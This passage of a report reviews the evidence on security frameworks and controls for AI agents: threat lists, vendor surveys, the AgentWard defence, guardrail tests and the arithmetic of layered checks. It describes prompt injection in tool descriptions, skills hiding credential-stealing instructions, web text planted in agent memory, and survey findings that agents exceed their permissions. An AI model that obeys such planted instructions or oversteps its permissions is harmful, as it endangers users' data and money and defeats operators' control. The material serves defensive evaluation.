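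The scores for each phase are less informative than they look. The researchers sorted whole threat categories into phases and put memory poisoning under development, although an attacker would usually poison an agent's memory while the agent is running. They did not score retirement as a phase. Every threat also counts equally, so ignoring an obscure leak through an agent's planning software lowers a framework's score as much as ignoring a common kind of injection. One certified professional did the first review of the threats, and the paper describes them as plausible rather than confirmed.

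The paper's summary also understates coverage in one place. It says that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, but OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to agents' identity, which requires moderate or better guidance on at least 11 of them.

Older security methods also find many of the threats to AI systems. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists 48 threats to a protocol that lets agents make payments. It compares this list with the results of STRIDE, a method from ordinary software security that sorts threats into six kinds, such as forged identities and tampering. Five runs of an automated version of STRIDE found 32 of the 48 threats, or two thirds, at least in part. Two reviewers agreed that 15 of the other 16 were distinct threats that STRIDE had missed. The comparison favored the paper's list, because STRIDE was measured against it.

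Some researchers treat coverage of known attacks as validation. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) proposes a framework with seven layers, from infrastructure to monitoring, and evaluates it by matching the layers to the attack tactics in MITRE ATLAS. Every tactic matches at least one layer. Data theft, for example, matches the data and infrastructure layers. This is a useful check for gaps, but the evaluation did not test whether those layers prevent data theft.

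### Do organisations carry them out?

Most of the figures on adoption come from companies that sell security products, and some of them change meaning as they travel.

The claim that 60% of organisations cannot quickly stop a misbehaving agent comes from Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*. Kiteworks sells software for controlling how companies share sensitive data. It surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders and also found that 63% of organisations could not restrict agents to their intended purpose. Companies were better at watching agents than at stopping them. The full version of the findings, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, reports that 58% had monitoring and 59% had human review.

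Kiteworks surveyed 459 people in the second quarter of 2026 and concluded that the gap had widened. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives the share with a kill switch as 30% in some places and 21% in another. The two figures may measure different things, because the 30% refers to a formal, documented ability to stop an agent, while the passage with the 21% describes an automated mechanism. Neither is directly comparable with the earlier 40%, which came from a smaller survey that asked about stopping agents quickly.

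More than a third of the respondents had no AI in production, so they had less need of a kill switch. But even if every kill switch belonged to a company with AI in production, only about 47% of those companies would have one. Of the companies with AI in production, 23% had never tested their ability to stop an agent.

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) uses scans of developers' computers, so its figures aren't distorted by people misremembering or flattering themselves. It reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. Of those developers, one in seven had some security finding and one in 12 had a finding that Snyk rated "high or critical". SC Media's figure for "critical" issues therefore includes the less serious "high" ones.

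SiliconANGLE (2026) reports nearly 9,700 environments, so about 400 developers, or 4%, had a high or critical finding. A finding is a weakness or something suspicious in the setup, and it does not mean anyone has attacked the developer. Some findings were clearly serious, though. Snyk confirmed 392 cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions, the attack a dishonest parcel-tracking company could use against the support agent. Snyk published the data to launch a product that looks for such problems.

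Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their permissions, and 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey. Some of the other 92% may have seen an agent exceed its permissions only once, or may not know whether one has, so the 8% figure does not mean that this happens regularly at their organizations.

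*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), compiled by researchers without a product to sell, covers what developers disclose about 30 agents in use. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from their own safety tests. The researchers found documented outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Nine had no documented guardrails. A company may test an agent and keep the results private, but a retailer choosing between products cannot take those results into account.

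Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an independent assessment of 100 agents. The assessors scored each agent's exposure, potential damage and controls. The 11% pass rate depends on where they set the pass mark, but they also found that nearly all the agents combined the conditions that would let an attacker take them over with a single hostile document.

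Together, these sources make it fairly clear that many organisations run agents without the controls the frameworks recommend, but they are much weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

### Do the controls reduce harm?

Kiteworks has the only figures here that link a broad set of controls to real incidents. It counted how many of 11 controls each organisation had, including a kill switch and central logging. Among organisations with two or fewer controls, 91% reported AI incidents, compared with 34% of those with nine or more.

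The difference is large, but it does not show that the controls caused it. Only 32 organisations were in the top group, and companies that can afford nine controls probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better staff. Kiteworks also contradicts itself by explaining elsewhere in the report why the weakest organisations are "documenting fewer incidents". It admits another inconsistency: 33% of respondents said they forward AI access logs to a central system, but only 29% said they generate them.

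An experiment could separate the effect of the controls from these other differences. The obvious candidate is AgentWard, because it defends an agent at every step of a run. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, built it in April 2026 as an add-on for the open-source agent OpenClaw. It has five layers:

1. **Foundation scan:** checks skills and settings before the agent starts reasoning.
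2. **Input sanitisation:** looks for injected instructions in the results that tools return.
3. **Cognition protection:** checks attempts to change the agent's memory files.
4. **Decision alignment:** has a language model review what the agent proposes to do.
5. **Execution control:** blocks commands that match known dangerous patterns.

Information passes between the layers. In the first of two case studies, a user installs a skill with hidden instructions to steal credentials. The first layer detects that the skill's contents do not match its description, but the evidence is too weak to justify blocking the skill, so the layer passes on a warning. When the agent later plans to read a sensitive file during an ordinary programming task, the fourth layer compares the plan with the user's request and the earlier warning. The fifth layer then tightens the agent's permissions and blocks the action.

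In the second case, a web page contains an instruction that the agent might save to its memory and act on in a later conversation, for example by running commands that overload the computer. The third layer blocks the change to memory. If that layer failed, the fifth could still block the commands.

These cases show why it can help to carry a suspicion from one step to the next, but not how often AgentWard works. Zhang and colleagues do not report an attack success rate, a false alarm rate or a comparison with an unprotected OpenClaw, and they say they wanted to demonstrate the design rather than test it exhaustively. Even an excellent result would not be evidence about training data or retirement.

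*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes the kind of test that AgentWard needs. The researchers run each attack twice, first with OpenClaw unmodified and then with an added layer that sends risky actions to a person for approval. The first run shows how many attacks the model and OpenClaw's own permissions stop, so the difference between the runs shows what the new layer adds.

A result is hard to interpret without a first run that has the defences turned off. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 61 of 205 attacks succeeded against ArkClaw, a version of OpenClaw with its own defences. That number is worrying, but it does not show how many of the other 144 attacks failed because of the defences.

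Researchers who have made the comparison report mixed results. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested three free add-ons for agents, ClawKeeper, SecureClaw and Shield, on five models. Some combinations did worse with the add-on than without it, and some gained safety by completing less useful work. *AgentCanary* concludes that a defence has to be tested with the model and tasks it will protect. In *ASEval* (2026), two ready-made filters caught less than 18% of harmful runs. The better results in earlier tests came from restricting what an agent can do.

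### Independent tests of commercial products

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent trial of a complete commercial suite, though several groups have tested one part, the filters.

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard ranked first, catching 96.5% of the risky requests, but it also blocked 9.6% of the harmless ones. The comparison appears to come from DKnownAI Guard's developer, so buyers have good reason to repeat it.

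A consultancy's test on different material had a different winner. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, tested commercial filters on 80,000 prompts in Dutch. Cisco AI Defense did best, with an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. Sendín advises companies to test filters in their own language and field, which is sensible, because a score on Dutch prompts is a weak guide to how a filter will handle English product complaints.

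Professional testing laboratories are starting to develop tests for AI security products. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 test scenarios, and the laboratory says that no vendor commissioned the work. The scenarios cover a model's inputs and outputs and what the system retrieves. They would not show whether a suite can find an unlisted agent or help to shut one down. NSS Labs announced its own testing initiative in March 2026.

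There are now rules for such tests as well. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include security vendors and testing laboratories, approved its guidelines in September, according to AMTSO (2026). The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), asks testers to do three things that vendors' tests often leave out:

- check that each attack succeeds when the product is switched off
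- count a refusal by the model separately from a block by the product
- measure how much legitimate work the product prevents

The first two matter because models have become harder to fool. If a model ignores 99% of injections, a useless product placed in front of it will appear to stop 99% of them. The draft covers attacks on training data only if they show up in an agent's behaviour, and it leaves out audits of how a company governs its AI. A product could therefore do very well under these rules even if nobody had tested most of the lifecycle.

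Firewall test results suggest that independent tests of AI security products will find large differences between them. SecureIQLab (2026) ran more than 4,500 attacks against 12 cloud firewalls on identical equipment, and their security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%. Firewalls have been on sale for decades, and there is little reason to expect products only a year or two old to be more consistent.

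### How much do extra layers add?

People who recommend security at every stage often argue that several imperfect checks add up to a strong one. That depends on how much the checks have in common.

Suppose the support agent has three checks, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If the checks fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing and 10% get through. Out of 1,000 hostile emails, one would lead to a wrong refund in the first case and 100 would in the second.

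Real systems fall somewhere in between. The number that matters for the second check is how many attacks it stops among those that have already beaten the first:

| How the checks fail | Share passing the first | Share of those passing the second | Share of those passing the third | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Partly on the same attacks | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
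| Always on the same attacks | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The integrator cannot tell which row applies from a vendor's figure of 90% for each product. To find out, the integrator can collect the emails that the first check wrongly lets through and send them to the second.

Three filters that all look for suspicious wording are likely to be near the bottom row, because an attacker who finds harmless-looking wording can beat all of them with it. If 5% of attackers can write such an email, adding more filters of this kind will never bring the rate below 5%. A refund cap ignores the wording, so harmless-looking wording doesn't help an attacker get past it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about AgentWard, whose layers they deliberately base on different kinds of evidence so that one trick cannot defeat them all.

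A stolen credential can also turn separate checks into one, as the owner's token did at LiteLLM in October 2026.

False alarms also accumulate across layers. If each of the three checks wrongly blocks 2% of honest requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Independence therefore helps stop attackers but also means more honest requests are blocked. The retailer should weigh those false alarms when deciding whether a third check is worthwhile.

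### What ordinary software can teach

The evidence for secure-development programmes in ordinary software is older, but it has similar weaknesses. The best-known example, Microsoft's comparison of Windows Server 2003 with its predecessor, had no control group.

Microsoft published a security bulletin when it fixed a serious flaw, so it could compare two versions of Windows by counting bulletins over the same length of time. The support agent has no similarly consistent record. A successful injection may leave only a strange reply in a log, and the provider can change the model from one month to the next. A fall in reported incidents could mean that the agent has become safer, that attackers have lost interest, or that nobody is reading the logs.

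A company with fifty agents could run a better study than Microsoft's. It could pick 25 at random to receive a new set of controls first, send the same test attacks to all fifty each month, and compare how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate requests fail in each group. After six months, it would give the controls to the rest. This would work for permissions, filters and approval rules. Randomising a design decision, such as whether an agent should issue refunds at all, would be harder, and very few companies would see enough real attacks to measure the effect on losses.

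### Objections to the whole approach

A common complaint is that lifecycle frameworks reward paperwork. An auditor can easily check that a document exists, but checking that the procedure in it works takes much longer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI developers' published safety policies, acknowledges that its own method has this problem, since a developer could get credit for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack the necessary expertise. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* warns that a documented procedure for stopping an agent is not a tested control. LiteLLM, for example, had put the exposed key on a list of keys to cancel, but the key could still be used.

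Auditors would avoid much of this problem by asking better questions. They can ask when the retailer's staff last used the kill switch, how many minutes it took and whether the old credentials still worked afterwards, rather than whether the retailer has a kill switch. Some documents are also useful in their own right. Without a record of which emails went into training, the integrator could not remove the bad ones.

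Security tools create their own risk because they need access to what they protect, as the poisoned scanner at LiteLLM showed in March 2026. Even listing the tools on a local MCP server can be dangerous, because a scanner may have to start the server, which means running the program it is supposed to vet.

This is a good reason to be selective, and particularly not to buy a broad suite for a single agent. It is a weaker argument against checks in general, because many of them need very little access. A scanner can examine a model file on an isolated computer that holds no credentials, and a posture tool can usually work with read-only access to settings. The refund cap needs no new product. Before adding a tool, the integrator should ask what an intruder could do with the tool's access, as it would for the parcel tracker.

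The most serious objection is that basic access control may bring most of the benefit. Better control of credentials would have stopped three of the four main attacks of 2025 and 2026. The incidents that people reported to Kiteworks also support the objection. The most common was employees exposing sensitive data to AI, at 20%, followed by the use of unapproved AI tools, at 19%. An agent had exceeded its authorised scope at 13% of organisations, and 9% reported prompt injection or other manipulation. Some injections probably went unnoticed, but much of the trouble clearly comes from ordinary failures to control who may send which data where.

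Access control does not stop some attacks. The support agent stayed within its permissions when the false note in its memory led it to direct 37 customers to a fraudster's website. Narrow permissions also cannot remove a backdoor from a model, although they limit what the model can do when someone triggers the backdoor.

The objection is right about where a company with little money should start, but access control also takes work at nearly every stage of the lifecycle. Someone has to choose permissions during design, check them at deployment, review them when the agent gains a new tool and cancel them at retirement.
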